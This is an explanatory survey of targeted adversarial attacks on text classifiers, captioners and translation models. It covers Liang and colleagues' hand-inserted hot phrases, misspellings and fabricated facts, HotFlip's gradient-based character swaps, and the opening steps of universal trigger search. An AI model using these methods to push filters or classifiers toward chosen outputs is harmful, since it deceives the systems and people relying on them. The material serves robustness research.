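# Targeted attacks on text classifiers, image captioners and sequence-to-sequence models

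## What a targeted attack is, and the three kinds of model attacked

A targeted attack changes a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a particular output the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker might want a program that sorts texts by topic to label a description of a company as a building, a program that captions photographs to give a whole sentence about a teddy bear for a picture of a stop sign, or a translation system to produce a single chosen word. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, meaning an input, usually changed only slightly, on which the model errs.

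Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in their work on image classifiers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and they already worked with chosen labels. They altered assorted photographs so slightly that a person can hardly tell the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every example shown in the paper as an ostrich. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input that the network gets wrong because of a small, well-crafted change.

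An untargeted attack only needs the output to be wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write C(x) for the class that the model gives to an input x, and C*(x) for the correct class. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t and looks for an input x′ close to x with C(x′) = t, while an untargeted attack accepts any x′ close to x with C(x′) ≠ C*(x). They regard the untargeted attack as weaker, since an attacker could always run a targeted attack for every wrong class and keep the result that changes x least. They report results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one. Any success rate depends on how the target was chosen, because an attack is much easier when the attacker can pick a convenient target.

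An accidental mistranslation in 2017 shows why it matters which wrong output a model produces. On 15 October a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit, with a short Arabic greeting. Facebook's automatic translation turned "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, then released him after questioning him and realising the mistake. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Facebook apologised.

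The cause of the error is less certain than later retellings suggest. Magid says the colloquial greeting and "hurt them" differ by one letter, and *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) also opens with a one-character explanation. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, could not agree on which other word the system had confused with the greeting, and one found a rare dictionary sense of the word the man had actually used, "to attack by morning". Whatever the cause, the episode illustrates Ebrahimi and colleagues' point that translating "good morning" as "attack them" is much worse than translating it as "fish bicycle", even though both count equally as successes for an untargeted attack.

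Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show whether slightly increasing each number in the input would raise or lower a score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with confidence scores. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) observed that targeted attacks typically need white-box access, and suggested that this might explain why most attacks on language models up to then were untargeted.

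Attackers who can't inspect a model usually build the attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the hidden model. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small networks for handwritten digits. Images that fooled one network every time caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others. Those rates count errors of any kind, but a targeted attack transfers only if the second model also gives the chosen output, which is a much stricter requirement.

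### How the three kinds of model produce an output

A text classifier takes a text and returns one score per class. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, attacked one that sorts short encyclopaedic descriptions into 14 classes, including Company, Building and Film. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 become probabilities of 69%, 25% and 6%. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

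An image captioner has to produce a sentence. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) mainly attacks Show-and-Tell, in which an image encoder condenses the photograph into a vector of features and a decoder then writes the caption word by word. The decoder begins with a start symbol. At each step it combines the word it has just produced with its internal state, computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and applies softmax. It stops when it produces an end symbol.

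A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, which reads one sequence and writes another, as in translation or summarisation, pairs a text encoder with the same kind of decoder. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the encoder reads the text as embeddings, one vector for each word, and updates an internal state after each one. The encoder then passes its final state to the decoder as a summary of the whole input. These early captioners and translators used recurrent networks. Most later systems use transformers, but they also produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from logits, so the definitions still apply.

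The output sentence depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities at each step. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word every time. Beam decoding keeps several unfinished sentences and compares their total probabilities. Suppose a caption can begin with "A" (60%) or "The" (40%), and the best next word has a probability of 50% after "A" and 90% after "The". Greedy decoding picks "A" and gets a two-word opening with probability 0.30. Beam decoding with a width of two keeps both first words and finds the more probable opening, which begins with "The" and has probability 0.36.

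Forcing a word into the output changes the logits of every word after it, and an attack built against greedy decoding may fail against beam search, or the reverse. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed their gradients with greedy decoding because correct gradients through beam search would have required a different and more computationally demanding model. When they compared attackers, they also used greedy decoding in the attacked model.

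### What an attacker can ask for

Belinkov and Glass group the early targeted attacks by what the attacker specifies: a class for text classifiers, whole captions or single words for image captioners, and words to omit, replace or include for seq2seq models. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) found no standard set of goals for seq2seq attacks and made a more detailed list. Together, the two surveys give six goals.

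| Goal | The attack succeeds when | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen class | the chosen class gets the highest score | Liang and colleagues |
| An exact output | the output matches a chosen sentence | Chen and colleagues |
| Words to include (keyword attack) | every chosen word appears somewhere in the output | Chen and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| A word to omit (mute attack) | one chosen word has gone from the output | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
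| A word to replace (push attack) | a chosen new word stands in place of an old one | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| Every word changed | no word of the original output survives | Cheng and colleagues |

Papers use different names for these attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the mute attack "controlled" and keep "targeted" for the push attack, and Cheng and colleagues call the last goal "non-overlapping". That goal fits the definition of a targeted attack awkwardly, since it rules out one output without choosing another, but Roth and colleagues still list it as targeted. Cheng and colleagues place it between untargeted and keyword attacks in difficulty. Their formula for it is looser than their description because it only requires the word at each position to change, so an output that shifted the old sentence along by one place could pass.

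The number of possible outputs varies widely between these goals. Roth and colleagues point out that with two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With 14 classes, the attacker has 13 wrong ones to choose from. The translation models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had output vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words. Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but with so many possible outputs, an exact sentence might be a harder target than a class. A keyword attack is a natural compromise because it leaves the rest of the sentence to the model.

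Changing one word can be enough to change the meaning of a translation. Cheng and colleagues give the example of the German translation "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten" (a policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order). With "verhaftet" (arrests) in place of "hilft" (helps), the policeman arrests the protesters instead.

The same sentence shows both the use and the weakness of BLEU, the score by which many of these works compare two texts. BLEU takes the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in one text that also occur in the other, computes the geometric mean of these four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than its reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers, and a higher score means the texts are more alike. The German sentence has nine words, not counting the comma. After the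 swap, 8 of 9 single words still match, as do 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.75.

So reversing the meaning lowers the BLEU score by a quarter, and a faithful paraphrase could easily lower it more. BLEU is good for checking that an attack on one word has left the rest of a translation unchanged, or how close a caption came to the one the attacker wanted, but it doesn't measure whether the changed word matters.

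### Turning the goal into a quantity to minimise

Szegedy and colleagues began with the problem in its plainest form: find the smallest change r for which the model gives x + r the chosen label, while every pixel stays within its permitted range. Solving that exactly is hard. They therefore minimised a sum of two terms, the size of the change times a weight c, plus a loss that is large as long as the model gives the chosen label a low probability. Many later targeted attacks follow the same template:

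minimise: attack loss + weight × size of the change

Chen and colleagues apply the weight to the loss, so a larger weight makes the attack more likely to succeed but also makes the change more visible. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the size of the change, so a smaller weight has that effect. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so Chen and colleagues start at 1, raise it tenfold until an attack succeeds, and then search between the values that work and those that fail.

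Carlini and Wagner describe three common ways to measure the size of a change to an image: the number of pixels that differ (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). They decline to say which comes closest to human perception. An attack can also replace the size term with a hard limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, allow changes to at most 20% of the characters in a text.

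For the attack loss, the obvious candidate is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, the same quantity that training usually minimises. Carlini and Wagner used a margin loss instead, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes out. It works on the logits directly: take the highest logit among the target's rivals, subtract the target's own logit, and stop counting once the result reaches a floor. In their version the floor is zero. Chen and colleagues set it at −ε, so that the target has to lead by a margin ε:

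margin loss = max(−ε, best rival's logit − target's logit)

Take a captioner with a vocabulary of three words, an attacker who wants "bear", and ε = 1. The logits below are invented.

| Stage | dog | cat | bear | Best rival − target | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partly altered | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Fully altered | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

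In the second row "bear" already has the highest score, but it leads by less than 1, so the loss can still fall. In the third row it leads by 1.2 and the loss has reached its floor, so the optimiser can now improve the result only by shrinking the change. The log-probability loss has no such floor. In the third row "bear" has a probability of 67% and a loss of 0.41, so the optimiser would still be partly raising a score that is already the highest.

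To target a whole sentence, the attacker adds up one margin term for each position. Once a word leads its rivals by enough, its term stops influencing the optimization, so the effort goes to the remaining words. To remove a word from the output, Cheng and colleagues reverse the subtraction, taking the original word's logit minus that of its highest-scoring rival. How much the choice of loss matters seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that losses based on logits produce better attacks on image classifiers than losses based on probabilities, but the two gave similar results in their own captioning experiments.

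### Why pixels can change a little and words cannot

The change to an image can be very small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest step that the image format can record. Such small changes cause errors because of their direction. One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks misread every image after an optimised change with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise about five times as large made it misread 5% of them.

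Text can't be changed in such small steps. The classifier that Liang and colleagues attacked represents the letter "c" as a row of numbers with a 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else. Lowering the 1 to 0.98 and putting 0.02 in fourth place gives a valid vector that doesn't represent any letter. Word embeddings have the same problem, because most points between two words don't correspond to a word. An attacker can adjust an embedding freely and then switch to the nearest real word, but the switch may undo the effect of the adjustment. When Cheng and colleagues tried this for keyword attacks on 100 texts, all 100 failed.

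Belinkov and Glass name two difficulties in attacking text: there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and gradients do not apply directly to an input made of separate symbols. A third difficulty is that changing one word can change the correct answer, whereas a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a change of one brightness step. Roth and colleagues use an example in which an attacker wants "22°C" to appear in a German translation of "Save me it's over 100°F". Changing 100 to 102 in the English achieves this, and the result is a real error because the correct translation of the altered sentence says 102°F. If the attacker had typed 22°C into the English instead, the same output would have been correct.

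Liang and colleagues tried a standard method for attacking image models on text. They took a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle and changed its characters according to the gradient. The classifier's label changed from Means of Transportation to Company, but stray letters filled the spaces between the words and made the text hard to read. They concluded that an attack should also make changes that readers don't notice and leave the text able to serve its purpose. For example, a spam message that gets past a filter is useless to the spammer if it no longer advertises anything.

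## Moving a text into a chosen class by hand

Liang and colleagues turned to a slower procedure after the standard method for images garbled their description of a Suzuki motorcycle. They used the classifier's gradients to find the words its decision depended on, then rewrote each text by hand around those words. They posted the work in April 2017 and published it at IJCAI, an international AI conference, in 2018.

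### The two classifiers

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, designed the network used in most of the examples. It represents each character of the text as a row of 70 numbers, one for each character in its alphabet, with a single 1 among zeros. The network accepts up to 1,014 characters, so its input is a grid of 70,980 numbers, similar to the grid of pixels in an image. Six convolutional layers detect patterns in short runs of neighbouring characters, and three more layers use those patterns to compute a score for each class.

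The training texts came from DBpedia, a collection of information extracted from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues picked 14 non-overlapping classes and drew 40,000 training texts and 5,000 test texts from each. Their character networks misclassified 1.6% to 2.0% of the test texts, so an attacker had to change predictions that were nearly always correct.

The other network, from Kim (2014), *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, works on whole words. It represents each word by 300 numbers, which an earlier model had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. Filters slide along the text, covering three, four or five words at a time, and the network keeps only the strongest response of each filter. A single phrase that produces a strong response can therefore have a large effect on the classification, wherever it appears in the text.

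Liang and colleagues ran this word-level network on 10,662 movie reviews, 3,775 product reviews and 10,606 short expressions of opinion. Kim's best versions had labelled 81.5%, 85.0% and 89.6% of these correctly. Liang and colleagues say the opinions are labelled objective or subjective, although Kim had used them to tell positive opinions from negative ones. Each of the three collections has only two classes, so only the 14-class experiments can show whether an attacker can choose which class a text is moved into.

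### Why the image method makes text unreadable

The method that failed on the motorcycle text is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. It starts from the cost, the quantity that training minimises, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the cost for every number in the input, keeps only its sign, and moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost:

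change = ε × sign(gradient of the cost)

The change to each input is tiny, but the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the change shifts the model's score by ε × m × n, although no input moves by more than ε. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by 10. In their best-known example, ε was 0.007, about one brightness step.

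After altering the numbers, the attacker has to turn them back into characters, and this fails for spaces. Zhang and colleagues' alphabet has no entry for the space, so a space is encoded as a row of 70 zeros. A letter's 1 is still by far the largest number in its row after FGSM, so the letter is recovered correctly. In a space's row, however, the largest number is now ε, in a position that belongs to some letter, so the space turns into that letter.

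That would explain the stray letters between the words of the motorcycle text, as in "Thea Suzukic DR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle", and why so many of them are a, b or c. FGSM moves every number by the same amount, which leaves many letters tied for the largest value, and a program that takes the first of them will usually pick one near the start of the alphabet.

Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the few characters with the largest gradients, which produced misspellings such as "purboce matorcycle". The text was easier to read than before, but any reader would have noticed the changes.

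### From hot characters to hot phrases

The gradient was still useful for finding out what the classifier pays attention to. A large gradient at a character means that the cost is sensitive to that character, whichever way it moves. For the character-level network, Liang and colleagues worked up from characters to phrases:

1. Compute the gradient of the cost for every training text.
2. In each text, mark the 50 characters with the largest gradients as "hot".
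3. Call a word hot if it contains at least three hot characters.
4. Join neighbouring hot words into a hot phrase. A hot word that stands alone also counts as a phrase.
5. For each class, collect the hot phrases from all its training texts and count them.

The phrases that came up most often in a class are its hot training phrases. For Building, the top five were "historic" (7,279 occurrences), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418) and "located" (2,604). The class has 40,000 training texts, so "historic" was hot in at most 18% of them. The top ten also include "is a" and "is", which have nothing to do with buildings. The rule in step 3 should have excluded both because "is" has only two characters, so the actual procedure must have differed a little from the published description.

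For the word-level network they skipped the first steps and looked directly for the word vectors with the largest gradients.

Hot training phrases are candidates for insertion. To decide where to change a particular text, the attacker computes the gradient for that text alone and finds the phrases that contribute most to its current class, which Liang and colleagues call hot sample phrases. To get a company's description classified as Building, the attacker inserts words from the Building list next to the description's hot sample phrases, or changes those phrases themselves.

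### Inserting a word or a fact

Liang and colleagues changed the classification of a text about the Uganda Securities Exchange by inserting one word. The network had classified the original text as Company with 99.7% confidence. They put "historic", the top hot training phrase for Building, directly before the hot sample phrase "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded", and the network then classified the text as Building with 88.6% confidence.

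The rest of the text is about trading, a central bank and a bond listing, and no person would take it for a description of a building. But "historic" appeared mostly in descriptions of buildings in the training data, and the network evidently gave it more weight than everything else combined. The word doesn't quite fit an exchange that opened in 1998, though a reader would probably overlook that.

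Most texts needed more than one hot phrase, and a row of stray words would be easy to notice. Liang and colleagues therefore borrowed from natural language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text by rewording it. The mark can go in a phrase that adds little or in a remark that readers could take for granted. The researchers put several hot phrases into one such remark.

Some of the inserted remarks were true. A text about *Hot Issue*, a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, mentions the label YG Entertainment. A web search for the label's name together with hot phrases for the Company class led to a Wikipedia description of it as "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea". This description contains the hot phrases "entertainment", "company" and "founded". Inserting it changed the classifier's prediction from Album, with 99.9% confidence, to Company,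 with 94.0% confidence.

When they found no suitable fact, they made one up. They edited a description of a light aircraft, the APM 20 Lionceau, to say that it "has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe". The classifier's label changed from Means of Transportation, with 99.9% confidence, to Film, with 90.2%. They based the forged facts on real people and things so that readers would believe them, and rejected any that a web search could disprove.

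The same approach worked on the word-level network. Inserting "boring" into a positive movie review made the network classify it as negative, and adding a clause with "awesome" and "amazing" made it classify a negative review of a music player as positive with 87.3% confidence. These cases are less convincing than the aircraft example, because an aircraft is still an aircraft after appearing in a film, whereas adding praise to a complaint changes the opinion at least a little.

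### Misspelling a word

An attacker can also change a hot sample phrase directly, as long as the change looks like an ordinary typo. Liang and colleagues used common misspellings from a published collection, or replaced a character with a similar-looking one, such as the letter l with the digit 1. A good change raises the loss for the source class (the text's current class) and lowers the loss for the target class.

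One example is a text about *Maisie*, a comedy that the film studio MGM first bought for Jean Harlow. Changing "film" to "flim", a common misspelling, in the hot sample phrase "comedy film property" changed the classification from Film, at 99.6%, to Company, at 99.0%.

The gradients show why this misspelling was promising. Turning "film" into "flim" changes four numbers in the input. In the second position, the number for "i" falls from 1 to 0 and the number for "l" rises from 0 to 1. The reverse happens in the third position. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives an estimate of its effect on the cost. These products can be calculated from the gradients that Liang and colleagues published.

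| Letter position | Number for | Change | Film gradient | Effect on Film's cost | Company gradient | Effect on Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | i | −1 | −0.01913 | +0.01913 | 4.61543 | −4.61543 |
| Second | l | +1 | 0.00707 | +0.00707 | −1.71717 | −1.71717 |
| Third | i | +1 | 0.01457 | +0.01457 | −3.50519 | −3.50519 |
| Third | l | −1 | −0.03177 | +0.03177 | 7.62243 | −7.62243 |
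| Sum | | | | +0.07 | | −17.46 |

All four changes should work in the intended direction, raising the loss for Film and lowering it for Company. But the sums are only linear estimates. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a number, and here each number changes by 1, the largest step the format allows.

The reported confidences show how far off the linear estimates are, assuming the loss is the usual negative logarithm of a class's probability. Film's probability fell from 99.6%, a loss of 0.004, to at most 1.0%, a loss of at least 4.6. The loss therefore rose by more than 4.5, while the linear estimate was 0.07. An attacker can use the estimate to choose between misspellings, but has to run the classifier to find out whether one works.

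Company also seems to have been an easy target. In every row its gradient is about 240 times as large as Film's, with the opposite sign. Softmax produces that pattern when two classes share nearly all the probability and one is about 240 times as likely as the other, which is close to 99.6% against 0.4%. Company was therefore probably the second most likely class before the attack. In that case its loss fell from about 5.5 to 0.01, roughly a third of the estimated fall. A misspelling that moved *Maisie* to a class to which the network gave almost no probability would have been stronger evidence that the attacker can choose any class.

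Zhang and colleagues had hoped that a network working on characters might learn to handle misspellings naturally. In this case it had not, and random typos still reduce the accuracy of much larger models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 downloadable language models sort users' requests by purpose. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy, typos did more harm than removing capitals, removing punctuation or swapping neighbouring words. The most accurate model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of the same size.

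Typos do less damage on other classification tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a 10% typo rate when judging whether one sentence follows from another, while typos did much more damage to mathematical reasoning. Both works used random typos and measured lost accuracy. An attacker who uses gradients to choose the typos might do more damage, but neither work tested that, or whether typos can produce a chosen class.

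### Removing words and combining the changes

Removal is the weakest of the three strategies because the attacker can delete only inessential words, such as some adjectives. In a description of the drama *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, Liang and colleagues deleted "British" from "seven-part British television series". The network's confidence in Film fell from 95.5% to 60.5%, but it still classified the text as Film.

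Removing phrases is more useful when combined with other changes. The classifier labelled a text about the Old Harbor Reservation Parkways in Boston as Building with 83.7% confidence. Liang and colleagues made three changes to it. Removing one hot phrase alone lowered that confidence by 27.3 percentage points, adding the invented sentence "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here" alone lowered it by 17.5, and writing "Castle Island" with the digit 1 in place of the l lowered it by 10.1. No single change altered the class, but all three together led the classifier to label the text Means of Transportation with 95.7% confidence.

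Together, the three changes lowered Building's probability by more than the sum of their separate drops. That sum would have left Building with about 29%, but it had at most 4.3% left. Softmax behaves this way because a sizeable change in the logits barely moves the probability of a class that is far ahead, but moves it a great deal when two classes are nearly level. An attacker can therefore succeed by combining several small changes that each look ineffective, which also keeps any single change inconspicuous.

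### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who can't see inside the model can find the important words by blanking them out. Liang and colleagues took the idea from fuzzing, in which security testers send a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what makes it fail. They cover one word of a text with blanks, submit the altered text, and compare its classification with that of the original. If the classification changes a lot, the classifier relies on that word. They then put the word back and cover the next.

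*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) had already used a similar test to explain a model's decisions. Scoring words by the effect of removing them later became common in black-box attacks on text, according to *AdvExpander* (2020), a paper on attacks that expand a text.

The blanking test needs one query per word, about 70 for the stock-exchange text. It works whether the classifier reads characters or words, so the attacker doesn't need to know which. About 80% of the phrases it found were also found using gradients. Some difference is expected, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a character rather than the loss of a whole word. Blanking may be the better guide here, since the attacker also changes whole words.

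Access to the weights therefore gave the attacker only a modest advantage here. This is in tension with Belinkov and Glass's view that targeted attacks typically need white-box access. But this method used gradients only to produce a list of phrases. A person did the rest, and could also work from a list produced without gradients.

### Twenty-six texts and 23 readers

Liang and colleagues report that, across 26 crafted cases, a text needed an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals, or about four changes in all. The network then gave the target class an average confidence of 84.7%. Most of the changes were insertions, which makes sense because only insertion can add many words typical of the new class.

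To test whether people noticed the changes, the researchers asked 23 students to classify original and altered texts and mark the places they thought someone had changed. The students correctly classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts, so the changes had not misled them about the subject. They marked 240 places, but only 12 of those were real changes, which is 2% of the 594 in the texts they read.

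A much larger study of automatic attacks, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), came to nearly the opposite result. In it, 378 people read reviews, some of which nine algorithms had altered by replacing words until a classifier got their sentiment wrong. The participants suspected computer involvement in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. In the reviews they suspected, they identified 45% of the changed words, and when told how many to look for, they found 52%. They correctly classified 71.9% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.8% of the originals.

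| | Liang and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 23 students | 378 adults |
| Who made the changes | the researchers | nine algorithms |
| Kind of change | insertion, misspelling, removal | word replacement |
| Original texts classified correctly | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| Altered texts classified correctly | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Changes that readers found | 2% | 45–52% |

Careful human editing may explain part of the gap, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words, asked about positive and negative opinions, and did not test insertions. Replacing a word can easily produce a sentence that no native speaker would write. An inserted fact can read perfectly well, and to spot it a reader would have to know, for example, whether a particular light aircraft ever appeared in a romantic film. This is probably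 a large part of why the students' detection rate was poor.

### What 26 hand-made examples can establish

Liang and colleagues state that their method can move a text to any class the attacker likes. But 14 classes give 182 pairs of different source and target classes, and 26 cases can cover at most a seventh of them. More importantly, they give no success rate for texts drawn at random. Their examples prove that such errors exist and that a patient person can find them. The 84.7% they report is the classifier's average confidence in those examples and does not measure how often an attempt fails.

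In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied a related task, in which 43 crowdworkers tried to make a classifier misjudge 170 randomly chosen movie reviews by swapping individual words. After each attempt, the workers saw the model's new prediction, and colours showed which words mattered most to it. They succeeded with 86% of reviews when they could swap words freely, and with 48.8% when they had to keep the meaning and grammar.

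Independent readers found that only 58% of the reviews in successful attacks still expressed their original opinion, so many of these successes were not real errors by the model. Roughly 28% of all attempts were valid adversarial examples, meaning altered texts whose correct label is known and which the model gets wrong. The automatic attack TextFooler changed the model's classification of 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of those kept their original opinion.

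These figures don't transfer directly to Liang and colleagues' attack, because the crowdworkers could not insert anything, faced a stronger model, RoBERTa, and had only one wrong class to aim for. But the figures show how far a success rate can fall when the texts are drawn at random and other people check the results. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the workers' results, since researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

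Manual work is also slow. To attack the character-level network, the attacker has to compute a gradient for each of the 560,000 training texts, though only once. Each further text requires one more gradient, and the attacker then has to find or invent a suitable sentence, test it and try again if it fails. As an indication of how long this can take, the crowdworkers spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, or almost half an hour each, though the times varied enormously. But their successful attacks took only 10.9 queries to the model on average, not counting the queries used to colour words, while TextFooler needed about 515 and another automatic attack about 141,000.

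The inserted facts also raise the question of what an attack should be allowed to change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) judges altered texts by whether they keep their meaning, stay grammatical, remain close to the original wording, and avoid suspicion. It proposes asking readers directly whether the meaning has changed, because they may rate two sentences as similar when a difference of a few words gives them different meanings. The 23 students answered questions about each text's class and about suspicious passages, but not about whether the altered text still made the same claims. The Lionceau text doesn't, because one of its claims is now false.

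How much an invented fact matters depends on the attacker's purpose. The correct class of the Lionceau text is still Means of Transportation, so the network's answer is a real error. A spammer wouldn't mind adding a harmless sentence, but an invented fact damages an encyclopaedia entry or a news report. *AdvExpander* also notes that insertions and deletions are more likely than replacements to make an adversarial example invalid, and gives this as a reason why later attacks have used them far less.

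Another reason may be that a program can look up a synonym more easily than it can invent a plausible film appearance. Automatic editing had already begun by July 2017, when Samanta and Mehta's *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* described an algorithm that deletes, replaces and inserts words.

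## Searching automatically for a text that gets a chosen class

Liang and colleagues used the gradient to find where to edit a text, but a person still had to decide what to write there. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient for both decisions. Its program estimates the effect of every possible one-character substitution, makes the most promising one, and repeats.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

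HotFlip applies the kind of estimate worked out above for "film" and "flim" to every possible swap. Replacing the letter a with the letter b is a vector v with −1 in the place for a, +1 in the place for b and zeros everywhere else. The loss J for an input x then changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by v:

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

Only two entries of v differ from zero, so only two terms of the product remain:

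estimated change in loss = (derivative of J for b) − (derivative of J for a)

Both derivatives belong to the position of the swap.

Using gradients makes the search faster. A text for Zhang and colleagues' network allows up to about 70,000 different swaps, and an attacker without gradients would have to run the classifier once for each. With gradients, one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give every derivative in the formula, which then requires only subtraction.

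HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a chain of swaps, because every later letter in the word shifts by one place. It divides the estimate for a chain of N swaps by √(2N), so long chains don't look better just because they change more numbers.

Each change also alters the gradient, so the program must recompute it before choosing the next change. The best single change may not be part of the best pair of changes, so the program uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising partly edited texts at each step.

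Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on AG News, a collection of news texts labeled World, Sports, Business, or Science/Technology. Changing at most 10% of the characters made the classifier give a wrong class with at least 90% confidence for more than nine texts in ten. Getting any wrong class with at least 50% confidence took changes to an average of 4.2% of the characters. Human readers were almost as accurate on the altered texts as on the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7% and 87.5%.

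Words proved much harder to swap than characters. *OutFlip* (2021) gives the formula for words, which is the same except that a vocabulary replaces the alphabet. But replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With these limits, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

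### Aiming the swap at one class

HotFlip looks for the swap that most increases the loss for the correct class. This makes it an untargeted attack, because the attacker doesn't choose which wrong class the text gets. In two of its examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a text from World to Science/Technology, and changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved another from World to Business.

To reach a chosen class, the attacker computes the loss for that class instead and looks for the swap that lowers it most. The formula stays the same, but the attacker now picks the swap with the most negative result. Suppose a text's correct class is World, the attacker wants Business, and the program is considering replacements for one letter "d". The derivatives below are invented.

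| Letter | Derivative of World's loss | Estimated change | Derivative of Business's loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (now) | 0.2 | | 0.1 | |
| p | 1.4 | +1.2 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| t | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| k | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

An untargeted attacker picks "p", which lowers the probability of World the most. But "p" also makes Business less likely, so Sports or Science/Technology must become more likely. An attacker who wants the text classified as Business picks "t" instead.

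With only two classes this conflict can't arise, because the probabilities add up to 1 and whatever one class loses the other gains. The gradients of the two losses therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and the swap that raises one loss most also lowers the other most. With three or more classes, the lost probability can go to any of several classes, so an attack that is good at causing errors may be poor at causing a particular one.

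Spam detection and sorting reviews into positive and negative each involve only two classes, so any attack that changes the predicted class also reaches the chosen one. With 14 topics, a success rate measures how often an attack reaches a chosen class only if the researchers counted just the texts that were assigned to the class they had picked.

### One phrase for many texts

The same estimate can produce a single phrase that works on texts the attacker has never seen. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, place a short trigger in front of every text in a batch and search for the trigger that lowers the target class's average loss:

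1. Start with a neutral trigger such as "the the the".
2. Compute the gradient of the target's loss at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate how much putting it in that position would change the loss.
4. Run the classifier on the most promising candidates, keep those with the lowest loss, and repeat with a new batch.

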